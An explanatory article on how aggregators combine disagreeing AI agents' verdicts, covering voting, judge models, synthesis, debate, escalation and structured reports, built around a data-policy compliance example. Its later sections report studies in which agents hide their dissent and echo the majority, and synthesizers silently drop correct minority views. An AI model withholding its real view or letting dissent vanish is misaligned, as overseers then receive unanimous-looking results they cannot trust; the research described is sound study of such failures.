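# Combining the verdicts of disagreeing AI agents: conflict rules, escalation and visible dissent

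## What an aggregator does when agents disagree

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools, such as a database search or a file reader, to work through a task. The model reads its instructions, chooses a step, and uses the result to choose the next one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes such agents from "workflows", in which program code sets the path in advance. Many working systems combine the two, with fixed code assigning work to agents.

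Fan-out is one of these combinations. The code sends the same task, or parts of it, to several agents that work in parallel, usually without seeing one another's work. Developers do this to save time or to get more than one opinion. Each agent returns a report, and an aggregator turns the reports into one outcome. The aggregator may be a few lines of code that count votes, another language model that reads the reports and writes a single answer, or a person.

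How much disagreement an aggregator has to resolve depends on whether the agents answer the same question. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* describes a system in which four agents analyse the same piece of customer feedback for sentiment, keywords, category and urgency, and a final agent gathers their outputs. Because the agents answer different questions, their answers rarely conflict. Anthropic calls this division of labour sectioning and distinguishes it from voting, in which several agents, or several runs of one agent, answer the same question. In a voting system, the answers can directly contradict each other.

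Companies use both kinds. In Anthropic's code review service, several agents examine a proposed change to a program, each looking for a different class of bug. A further step checks the candidate bugs against the code's actual behaviour, and the service posts the confirmed ones as comments. It never blocks the change by itself. In content moderation, several prompts can judge whether a post is inappropriate, and the operator sets how many must object. For compliance review, Microsoft's sample code sends a plan for launching an electric bicycle to a research agent, a marketing agent and a cautious legal agent at the same time. Multi-agent systems are also used for research, but according to Anthropic they use about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) as an ordinary chat.

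### One message and several verdicts

For example, a company might check its outgoing messages against one policy: no customer's personal data may go to an outside recipient without a signed agreement. Several agents read every message, and each returns a verdict, such as "violation" (a flag) or "clear". An account manager sends a consultancy a list of customers with their telephone numbers. One agent flags the message, and the others clear it.

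When agents disagree, the aggregator can do one of three things. It can decide by a rule fixed beforehand. Under majority rule, the message goes out. It can escalate, holding the message and handing the case to a person or a stronger reviewer. Or it can decide and report the dissent, meaning any verdict that differs from the outcome. The message still goes out, but the account manager or a compliance officer learns that one agent flagged it and why.

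Deciding requires no labour, but the outcome then depends entirely on the rule. Escalation takes somebody's time and delays the message. A report of the dissent takes little effort to produce, but somebody has to read it. If it arrives after the message has left, the company can only limit the damage, for instance by asking the consultancy to delete the list.

Silent resolution means giving a person or system one outcome without any sign that the agents disagreed. It can happen whichever side wins. An aggregator that stops the message because of the one flag, and reports to the account manager only that the message broke the policy, has also resolved the case silently, even if it records the disagreement in a log that the account manager never sees.

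Bugbot, a code reviewer from the software company Cursor, once worked this way. Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot* describes the version released in July 2025. That version made eight parallel passes over the same code change, with the parts of the change in a different random order each time. It then grouped similar bugs and used a vote to remove those that only one pass had found. Programmers saw the bugs that also passed later filters and were not told about the rest. The vote was sensible because a bug that several passes found independently was more likely to be real.

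Cursor measured quality mainly by the share of reported bugs that programmers fixed. That share rose from 52 percent to over 70 percent across 40 experiments, during which Cursor replaced the fixed passes with an agent that decides where to investigate further. But the measure covers only bugs that Bugbot reported, so it leaves out any real bugs that the vote discarded. To find those, a developer needs cases with known answers, and Cursor also tested on a set of code changes in which people had marked the bugs.

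Recall and the false-alarm rate measure these failures separately. Recall is the share of real violations that the system catches. If ten messages break the policy and the system catches eight, recall is 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean messages that the system treats as violations. Discarding lone flags can lower the false-alarm rate but can never raise recall.

### Why agents disagree

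A conflict rule treats every split alike, although splits have different causes. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of models that write configuration files for automated software builds, distinguishes three cases. If models differ because the task allows several defensible interpretations, combining several models helps. If only some models are capable enough, picking a better one helps. If the reference answer is wrong, the benchmark needs repair. Disagreements about a policy have at least five causes: random variation, different information, different readings of the rule, different values and error.

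Random variation is the simplest source of disagreement. A language model can return "violation" on one run and "clear" on the next, even when nothing has changed. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this variation in models that judge whether an agent's conduct was safe. They ran the identical prompt three times and took the majority result as the model's verdict. Repetition is the right response to chance, but it does not remove differences that persist across runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the spread of a single judge model's scores over ten runs with the spread across three judge models. Depending on the metric, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 within a judge and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, so most of the difference between those judges would remain after any number of reruns.

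Agents may also disagree because they have different information. Suppose one agent searches the company's register of signed agreements, finds none for the consultancy, and flags the message. The others read only the message, in which the account manager mentions "our agreement", and don't flag it. A majority vote would overrule the only agent that had checked the register. The aggregator should instead show every agent the search result and ask them all for a new verdict.

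Letting the agents discuss their disagreement seems less dependable, based on an experiment with mazes. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each of two agents a copy of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and had them agree on a route. In one exchange, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone. When a single agent received both half-maps, only about a third of the models did significantly worse than with a complete map. Mazes are very different from privacy policies, but the result favours giving one agent all the evidence over having agents discuss it.

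Even with identical facts, agents can read the rule differently. They may disagree about whether a contractor with a company mailbox is an outside recipient, or whether a customer's office number is personal data. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers examined the conflicts and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification, not to oversight.

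*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found the same thing in the marking of Thai bar-exam essays. On one contested answer, three human examiners and three models all identified the missing citation but disagreed about what mark the answer deserved. One examiner took the strict view on all three contested answers to the question, the other two took the generous view each time, and the models' marks fell in between. The study attributes the variance to the rubric rather than the raters.

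A vote can settle one such case, but the same split will return with the next similar message. For a lasting fix, the policy's owner needs to make the policy clearer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tried two ways to do this, both with analogies in American law. One gives the model instructions for interpretation, modelled on the canons courts use to read statutes. The other rewrites the rule repeatedly until models apply it more consistently. The paper describes the results as showing initial promise.

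Disagreements about values are harder to fix by drafting. Two agents may agree that the list contains personal data and that the consultancy is an outside recipient, but disagree about how much risk justifies stopping a message, for example when the agreement is approved but not yet signed. Weng and colleagues showed how much this threshold matters by writing a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy. Both covered the same risks but differed in phrases such as "any violation" and "clear and significant violations". Between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and almost all changes were from unsafe to safe. When a policy doesn't specify its threshold, each agent in effect applies its own. More evidence will not settle such a disagreement, so somebody with authority over the policy has to choose the threshold. Until then, a vote among agents mostly reflects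 which models the developer happened to install.

The remaining disagreements are plain errors, where an agent overlooks the attachment or misreads a clear rule. The response is to check the verdict against the message itself rather than weigh it as an opinion, as the verification step in Anthropic's code review does with candidate bugs, and to repair or replace an agent that keeps failing. Such errors are common enough to matter. Weng and colleagues also reworded their policy in ways that human annotators had certified as preserving its meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the usual jitter, and between 18 and 43 percent of all the changes were on clear-cut cases. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes from rewording beyond the usual jitter, but 31 percent of the changes it did make were on clear-cut cases.

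The mix of causes varies with the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders who sort texts into categories. In the more reliable of its source studies, the models' agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided the humans, so much of the disagreement there came from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. *Doc2CI*, by contrast, classified large disagreements and attributed only 1.2 percent of them to a task description with several correct solutions. A company therefore has to find out which causes are most common under its own policy. Counting verdicts will not show this, because one flag against several clears could mean that the lone agent made a mistake or that it was the only one to search the register.

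### What vendors advise and what their software does

Companies that sell tools for building agents warn about conflicts. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* advises against running agents concurrently when there is "no clear conflict resolution strategy" for contradictory results, or when combining the results lowers their quality. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) gives a similar warning and tells developers to design the aggregation before they build the agents. It suggests a majority vote, an average of confidence scores, or deference to the most specialized agent. The choice affects whether the message to the consultancy is sent. A majority vote releases it, deference stops it if the agent that flagged it is the privacy specialist, and an average could do either, depending on the confidence each agent reports.

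Amazon Web Services (AWS) goes further and recommends a dedicated arbiter, an agent that acts only when others conflict. *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* rates the risk of doing without one as high. The arbiter follows written policies, which developers keep in a separate store so they can correct a bad policy without reinstalling the arbiter. It uses confidence scores to resolve conflicting decisions, a priority order to settle competition for a shared resource, and rollback instructions for actions that broke a constraint. Conflicts that the arbiter cannot resolve go to a person automatically.

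This design suits agents that interfere with each other's work better than agents that vote. The AWS arbiter runs when an agent requests arbitration, but an agent that clears a message is not told that another agent flagged it, so it has no reason to make the request. In the message check, the code that collects the verdicts would have to detect the disagreement and call the arbiter. AWS also wants teams to track how often conflicts and escalations occur, and AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* adds that arbitration decisions should be visible in the system's monitoring data. These measures keep the engineers informed, but the account manager could still receive a result that doesn't mention the disagreement.

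Agent frameworks mostly leave disagreements unresolved. By default, the concurrent pattern in Microsoft's Agent Framework returns a list of all the agents' messages. The pattern is stable in both Python and .NET, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). Microsoft's *Concurrent Orchestration* explains that Semantic Kernel, another of the company's toolkits, also returns every answer, in no guaranteed order. In LangChain's LangGraph framework, the program stops with an error if two parallel steps write to the same field, unless the developer has supplied a "reducer", a function that combines the values. The reducer in LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* simply adds each value to a list. In Google's Agent Development Kit, each parallel agent can store its result under a separate name for a later agent to merge.

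These defaults preserve the dissent and leave the developer to resolve it. Microsoft (2025) lists voting, weighted consolidation and priority-based selection as the usual methods. However, the sample code that developers are likely to copy uses a language model instead. The example of a custom aggregator in Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation instructs a model to turn the experts' outputs into "one cohesive, concise summary" of under 200 words. Google's *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* has a model write one consolidated code review from separate reports on security, style and performance. A merged text can drop a minority view without trace, and neither set of instructions covers what to do when the reports conflict.

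## Letting a language model merge the answers

Unlike a vote, a language model that merges reports can consider the agents' reasons. In the message check, it could notice that only the agent that raised the flag had searched the register of agreements. In experiments, models sometimes side with a minority that has good reasons, but they often fail to. The outcome depends heavily on how the developer sets up the merging.

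### Where the dissent disappears

Developers mostly use three designs: a synthesizer, a judge and a discussion.

The code puts all the agents' reports into one prompt, a synthesizer model writes a new, combined answer, and the code passes on only that answer. The model leaves out dissent as it writes, especially if its instructions ask for a short, coherent summary, as those in Microsoft's sample code do. The original reports are lost unless the developer stores them.

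A judge picks one of the existing reports. The code collects them, often without names and in shuffled order, and the model ranks them or names the best. The code then returns the winner and drops the other reports, so the dissent is lost. The winning agent wrote its report without seeing the others, so it could not mention that anyone disagreed.

In a discussion, the agents first answer separately. Each then reads the others' answers and may revise its own. The rounds continue until the agents agree or reach a round limit, and a vote or a judge settles any remaining disagreement. Dissent disappears earlier than in the other designs, because the dissenting agent changes its verdict between rounds. The aggregator may then receive unanimous verdicts and have no disagreement to report. To keep a record of the dissent, the developer has to save each agent's first verdict.

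### Synthesis in medical systems

Medical systems often combine these designs to imitate a consultation among doctors. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six such systems with a method called MedAgentAudit.

| System | How it reaches one answer |
|---|---|
| ColaCare | A model summarizes the doctor agents' analyses, the doctors accept or reject the summary, and a final model decides |
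| MedAgents | Specialists recruited for the case go through a similar loop of summary and review |
| Multi-Agent Conversation | General experts discuss the case until a supervisor model finds a consensus |
| MDAgents | A moderator sorts cases by difficulty and sends harder ones to specialists or teams, whose reports go to a decision-maker |
| HealthcareAgent | A preliminary analysis goes through safety reviews, and one model integrates the results |
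| ReConcile | Agents revise their answers after reading one another's, then vote with weights for confidence |

The researchers ran each system on 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, three with text and three with images, using four models for each type of question. This produced 14,400 cases in total. All agents in a run used the same model. A separate model, Gemini-3-Flash, checked the agents' exchange at fixed steps for ten types of failure, without influencing the result. The list of failures came from 720 earlier logs, which GPT-5.2 coded before two clinical experts consolidated the results.

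In 5.11 percent of cases, a correct minority view appeared but the system kept the wrong majority answer. In 28.76 percent, the system relied on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence, which the study calls authority bias. These failures can favor either the majority or the minority. On one scan, an agent in the radiology role correctly saw enlarged brain ventricles, but the synthesizer sided with the two agents that considered them normal. On a pelvic scan, two specialists agreed on an answer, but the synthesizer chose a different one from the agent labelled "Radiology". In both cases, the system settled the conflict without rechecking the image.

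The 5.11 percent figure is a poor guide to a correct dissenter's chances, because the total includes cases with no correct minority. The more informative rate per step was 3.75 percent at the first synthesis and between 17 and 19 percent at the synthesis and decision steps of the second and third rounds. Authority bias appeared in 35.30 percent of first syntheses, 63.23 percent of second and 68.75 percent of third. Part of this increase is probably due to selection, because several of the systems stop once the agents agree, so only the more contested cases reach a third round. But the extra rounds did not make the synthesizer check the evidence more carefully. HealthcareAgent, which integrates the reports only once, showed authority bias in 10.6 percent of cases, compared with 49.44 percent for MedAgents.

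Synthesis can also hide a conflict when the answers match. In one case, three specialists chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The synthesizer described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Counting verdicts would not have revealed the conflict either, because all three were the same.

To validate the auditor, Zhu and colleagues had three medical experts review 400 cases, 20 marked and 20 unmarked for each failure type. By majority vote, the experts rejected 48 of the 200 marks and found six failures among the 200 unmarked cases. The auditor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.845. The experts agreed with one another only fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.631). If these error rates hold across the full set, the figure for authority bias is somewhat too high. The figure for suppressed minorities could be too high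 or too low, because even a small share of misses adds up when almost 95 percent of cases are unmarked.

These systems did not reliably give better answers than a single model on the same questions. They improved accuracy in some combinations of model and dataset but lowered it in many others, particularly where the single model was already strong.

### Judges that compare the reasoning

A judge does better when it sees exactly where the agents part ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor on this idea. It works in four steps:

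1. The program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with nearly the same meaning, which produces a tree. Shared steps form the trunk, and each disagreement forms a fork.
3. At each fork, a model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on every branch. It picks the branch with the better facts, logic and assumptions.
4. The program follows that branch to the next fork, until it reaches an answer. It can keep several branches open to guard against an early mistake.

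In the message check, the agents would agree that the list contains telephone numbers and that the consultancy is an outside recipient. They would disagree about whether a signed agreement exists, which somebody can look up.

Yang and colleagues also trained the judging model on pairs of correct and incorrect branches with different levels of support, so that it could not rely on popularity to pick the correct one. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average. The gain came from cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65.35 percent of these cases, compared with 6.70 percent for an ordinary judge model. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the figures were 81.82 and 72.73 percent.

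AgentAuditor also gave wrong answers in 2.72 percent of the GSM8K cases that a vote would have got right, and in 8.33 percent of those on AMC. At those rates, it is more accurate than a vote only if there is at least one recoverable minority for every 24 correct majorities on GSM8K, or for every ten on AMC. A recoverable minority is a case where the dissenting agents are right and the majority is wrong.

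The advantage shrinks as models improve. On GSM8K it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It disappears if all the agents make the same mistake or none finds the right answer. The tests used small models and relied heavily on mathematics, where a judge can check each step. Steps in a policy argument, such as whether a risk is "significant", are harder to check.

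Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested judging on a much larger scale. They had a model answer 16,278 multiple-choice questions many times and drew five pools of eight answers for each question, 81,390 in all. A judge model then ranked the eight explanations in each pool without seeing which option each one supported. The pools stayed fixed, so any difference in accuracy came from the rule for choosing among the answers.

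The rules differed in how much the ranking counted. An answer in place *i*, counting from zero, received a weight of (8 − *i*)^*t*, and the option with the largest total won. With *t* = 0, all answers count equally, so the rule is a majority vote, which was right 63.82 percent of the time. With *t* = 5, the top-ranked answer always wins, which was right 69.04 percent of the time. Values of *t* from 2 to 4 combine the ranking with the number of votes and did best, at 70.82 to 70.95 percent.

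The combined rules that were most accurate on exam questions never let one agent out of eight stop a message, however highly the judge ranks its flag. With *t* = 2, the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If one agent flags a message, seven clear it, and the judge ranks the flag first, the flag gets 64 points and the clears get 140, so the message goes out. The flag also loses with *t* = 3 and *t* = 4. With *t* = 2, two flags in the top two places would win by 113 to 91.

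Judging also helps less when voting already works well. With two answers per pool, following the top-ranked answer beat voting by 13.52 points. With 14 answers, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero, and with 16 it was slightly negative. On questions where more than 62.5 percent of the model's answers were correct, but not all of them, the judge lowered accuracy by 3.22 points. When hardly any answers were correct, the judge tended to rank wrong explanations above right ones. A system therefore cannot rely on the judge to identify a lone correct agent on a hard question.

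The design of the pools probably helped the judge. Each prompt asked the model to consider a different option on each attempt, which makes the answers more varied and may weaken the vote. In a test with another model, Mimo v2.5, voting reached 20.28 percent and the judge 57.73 percent when the model's optional reasoning was off. With reasoning on, voting reached 61.83 percent and the judge 64.79 percent. Developers should therefore compare the rules on their own agents' reports before choosing one.

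### Two advisers who discuss before a judge decides

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, combined discussion with judging. They selected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In each turn, both models identified the premise or step behind their disagreement, then kept their own answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when the models agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model gave the final answer.

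The weaker model was right 62.1 percent of the time with this procedure, 57.0 percent when it read independent arguments from both advisers, 49.2 percent when the advisers had to defend their original answers throughout, and 19.6 percent without advice.

But the judge contributed little to this result. In the cases the researchers checked, it adopted the advisers' shared answer 605 times out of 607, even though some disputes ended with both advisers wrong. The outcome depended almost entirely on which adviser gave way. The better adviser of each pair had started with the right answer on 64.6 percent of the questions on average, so always following that adviser would have done slightly better than the discussion.

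Discussion affected the two pairs of advisers very differently. Discussion between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking led to 67.6 percent accuracy, above Kimi's initial 64.9 percent. Discussion between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led to 56.5 percent, well below Claude's initial 64.4 percent and below the 59.3 percent from independent advice. GPT-4o switched answers in 86 percent of its moves, in both directions.

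In a comparison using the GPT-4o and Claude pair, collaborative discussion beat adversarial debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger tiers of judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn from the arguments in an open conflict, and that early agreement would cut that conflict short.

### Discussion compared with a vote

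Many studies credit discussion with gains that may come just from having several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by comparing five agents that voted immediately with five that first debated. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent across seven benchmarks, a vote reached 76.9 percent, and the best of nine debate set-ups reached 73.8 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 percent. Most of the gap between debate and voting with Qwen came from arithmetic and maths word problems. On the other five benchmarks, a two-round debate matched or slightly beat the vote.

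Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent puts weights on the possible answers. If the correct answer has weight *a* and all the weights sum to *s*, the agent is right with probability *a*/*s*. The agent then sees *n* answers, of which *c* are correct, and adds them to its weights, so its probability of being right becomes (*a* + *c*)/(*s* + *n*). If the agents it observes are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of *c* is *n* × *a*/*s*, and the expected new probability is still *a*/*s*. Individual agents move towards or away from the truth, but the average stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

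The result holds only if agents treat each other's messages as bare votes. An agent that can tell a good argument from a bad one would shift towards the truth on average, and later papers explore ways to achieve this. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents share confidence scores that track correctness and give confident answers more weight. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar improvement from training agents to better criticize what they read. Differences between models fit this explanation. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate improved little on voting with Qwen2.5-3B but gave a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory that gives conditions under which debate can beat the initial majority.

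The better decision rule also depends on the type of task. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three rules that required agents to agree, keeping the rest of the system fixed. With Llama 3 8B, voting was 13.2 points better on reasoning tasks, and consensus was 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks. Voting's lead on reasoning varied widely, from 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension to only 0.2 on a third test. Agents in the voting groups also talked for three rounds before they voted, so the comparison doesn't show whether discussion itself helps. Accuracy tended to fall slightly when agents had more rounds of discussion before a vote.

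Consensus did have an advantage on reading questions whose text contained no answer. Groups that had to agree scored higher than groups that voted, and requiring stricter agreement raised scores further. A compliance agent faces a similar situation when a message lacks the facts needed for a verdict.

Voting has the advantage of using fewer tokens. In an experiment on 2,450 medical questions, Ji and colleagues found that a vote among five answers was right 41.06 percent of the time and used about five times as many tokens as a single answer. A committee that read and revised its answers before a judge decided was right 42.20 percent of the time and used almost eleven times as many tokens as a single answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the committee still chose that wrong answer in 73.25 percent of cases.

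### Why correct agents give way

One reason for such losses is conformity, the tendency to adopt the majority's answer. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people went along with a unanimous group in about 32 percent of the trials in which it was wrong. Researchers now run similar tests on models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, a model answers after seeing seven others give the same wrong answer. According to the summary of earlier work in *CONCAT* (2026), repeated wrong answers can lead a model to abandon a correct one, but larger models and those confident in their first answer resist better.

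Conformity can overturn a correct majority. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that discussed a question about how spiders behave around people. Four began with the right answer, and none of the seven was more than 63 percent confident at first. By the third round, the group had settled on the wrong answer, and one of the four agents that were initially right gave it with 80 percent confidence.

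Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation for why discussion helps in some studies and fails in others. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees hides its view with probability *c* and repeats the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its own view with probability *a*. Open disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to the right answer than to the wrong one. A small correct minority grows if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, or equivalently if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the minority grows only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time.

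To estimate these rates in real models, the researchers compared what each agent told the group with its answer to a separate, private question. They tested nine models on tasks in which the group had to pool scattered clues. Discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. When the researchers made agents always go along with the majority, the gain from discussion almost disappeared.

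Using models that reason before they answer did not solve the problem. These models hid their views less often than other models, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only the clues that supported their own answer. Switching reasoning off in the same model did not consistently change how often it hid its view, but it made the model less likely to adopt the majority's answer and increased the gain from discussion. Telling an agent to speak up therefore helps only if the other agents can still be persuaded to change their answers.

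*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct minorities prevail. Across six datasets, agents that started out right but in the minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5 percent of discussions and succeeded in 5.8 percent. On ethical questions, which are probably the closest to disputes about a policy, they failed in 28.8 percent and succeeded in 1.9 percent. Increasing the group from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents search for evidence did, lowering the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on questions that require facts from several documents.

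## What each agent must report for a disagreement to be visible

An aggregator can reveal only the disagreements that the agents' reports contain. One-word reports would show that one agent flagged the message to the consultancy and the others cleared it, but not why. Agents could give their reasons in a page of prose, but a program cannot easily compare them in that form. Developers can avoid both problems with a fixed format that every agent fills in before it sees the others' answers.

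### The fields of a report

The example policy has two conditions, and a message breaks it only if both hold: (A) the message contains personal data, and (B) the recipient is outside the company and has no signed agreement. Two agents might return these reports on the message to the consultancy:

| Field | Agent that flags the message | Agent that clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Violation | Clear |
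| Rule applied | Personal data policy, version 3 | Personal data policy, version 3 |
| Condition A | Yes | Yes |
| Condition B | Yes | No |
| Evidence cited | Attachment, column "Mobile"; register search, no result | Attachment, column "Mobile"; message, "our agreement" |
| Examined | Message, attachment, register of agreements | Message, attachment |
| Not examined | Earlier correspondence | Register of agreements |
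| Confidence | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Both agents found personal data. The table shows that they disagree about condition B because only one of them searched the register.

Each agent must choose its verdict from a fixed list, because a program cannot count free-text answers such as "probably fine". The rule field holds the rule's identifier and version number. Without it, two flags look like agreement even if one agent objects to the telephone numbers and the other to a missing confidentiality notice. Programs that check code for faults already report this way. GitHub's *About SARIF output* describes SARIF, a standard format in which each finding includes the rule's identifier, a message and the location of the problem.

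Evidence is most useful as a quotation or a pointer, since a program can check whether a quoted passage occurs in the message. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), models had to say whether the evidence contained support for a claim, refutation of it, or both. Xu counted a side only if the model quoted a passage for it.

Confidence scores are harder to use. In the table, the agent that never opened the register is the more confident one, so weighting verdicts by confidence would favor the less informed agent.

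The aggregator's code should add the agent's model, version and hosting service to each report, because a model may not report them correctly. Models differ in strictness, and a flag from a model that flags often is weaker evidence than a flag from a lenient one. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models judged the same assertions, and Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in 22.1 percent of judgments. This seems to be mainly because Gemini was the strictest of the three. The hosting service can also affect verdicts. When Xu ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on two services with the same prompt, the verdicts matched on 217 of 279 claims.

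### Clear, not enough evidence, did not look, timed out

Suppose five agents check the message. One flags it, and one examines everything and clears it. Of the other three, one cannot tell whether an agreement exists, one skips the attachment because it cannot open the file, and one times out. An aggregator that counts only flags treats this as one agent against four, although only one agent cleared the message.

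If an agent looked and a fact was missing, the system should find the fact. If the agent did not look, the system should run the check with a tool that can open the file. If the agent timed out, the system should repeat the request. Xu allowed one retry after a connection failure but none after an unwelcome or unreadable answer, so that retries could not influence the results. In the main run with newer models, 21 of 1,140 requests needed a retry, and every retry succeeded. How to count an agent that never answers depends on the voting threshold.

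Security software has for years distinguished between the reasons a check can end without a pass or fail. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, a US government standard for checking computer settings, defines nine results for a single test. Besides "pass" and "fail", they include "error" when the program could not complete the check, for example because it lacked access rights, "notchecked" when it did not evaluate the rule, and "notapplicable" when the rule does not concern the system. SARIF also separates two kinds of unfinished check. On the standard's mailing list, OASIS (2019), which maintains it, explained that "open" means the user needs to give the tool more information, while "review" means a person needs to look because the tool cannot judge the matter.

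The distinctions are lost if any later program ignores them. GitLab's *SARIF "kind" not handled* reports a converter that ignored the field for the result type. Because a missing type counts as "fail", the converter could report a passed test as a vulnerability. The proposed fix would drop passed tests but treat "open" and "review" like "fail", which is cautious but still hides from the user that the tool had reached no finding. In the message check, it is more dangerous for the aggregator to make the opposite mistake and treat everything except a flag as "clear".

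### Matching free-text reports

When agents write prose, the aggregator must first work out which statements are about the same thing. One way is to merge similar reasoning steps, as AgentAuditor does. Yang and colleagues wanted to stop repetition from counting as evidence, because agents that share training data can reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning.

Matching can fail when the program separates statements that belong together. For example, one agent might write that a message "shares client mobile numbers", and another that it "discloses contact details of natural persons". If the program treats these as separate findings, a vote that discards any finding with only one supporter will remove both, although two agents found the same problem.

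The program may also merge statements that conflict. "The agreement is now signed" and "the agreement is not signed" differ by one letter, and a similarity measure may rate them as close. A language model can make the same mistake, as the medical synthesizer did when it merged incompatible rules for staging cancer.

Matching findings by location avoids some of these errors. In GitHub's format, each finding carries a fingerprint computed from the context of the problem's main location, so a program can recognize the same finding even if its wording changes. For outgoing messages, the rule, the condition and the quoted passage can serve the same purpose. Matching this way still fails when agents cite different passages for one problem, such as the attachment in one report and the recipient's address in another. It is therefore safer to compare the answers to each condition first, use a language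 model only for the explanations, and keep the original reports on file.

### When majorities contradict each other

The agents' answers on each condition reveal a further difficulty that their verdicts alone would hide. Suppose three agents check the message. Agent 1 finds that both conditions hold. Agent 2 finds personal data but believes that an agreement exists. Agent 3 finds no agreement but does not count customers' office numbers as personal data.

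| | A: personal data | B: outside, no agreement | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Every agent reasons correctly from its own findings. But a majority holds that the message contains personal data, a majority holds that the recipient is outside and has no agreement, and a majority holds that the message does not break the policy. Legal scholars first described this paradox in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract existed, and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

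List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They asked for a method whose results are complete (it accepts every statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The method should also meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: it works for any combination of reports, provided each report is itself complete, consistent and deductively closed.
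- Anonymity: it makes no difference which agent gave which report.
- Systematicity: the result for each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and the same rule applies to all statements.

No method meets all of these requirements if the statements include two separate conditions, their conjunction and its negation. The example shows why for three agents. "A", "B" and "no violation" each have two votes, so anonymity and systematicity require the method to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because "no violation" means that A and B don't both hold. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "violation", which implies A, a statement it has rejected. List and Pettit extend the argument to larger odd groups by adding pairs of agents whose votes cancel out. For an even group, a tie between "violation" and "no violation"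 is enough to prove the result. The result covers every threshold from one vote to unanimity, as long as the method applies the same threshold to every statement.

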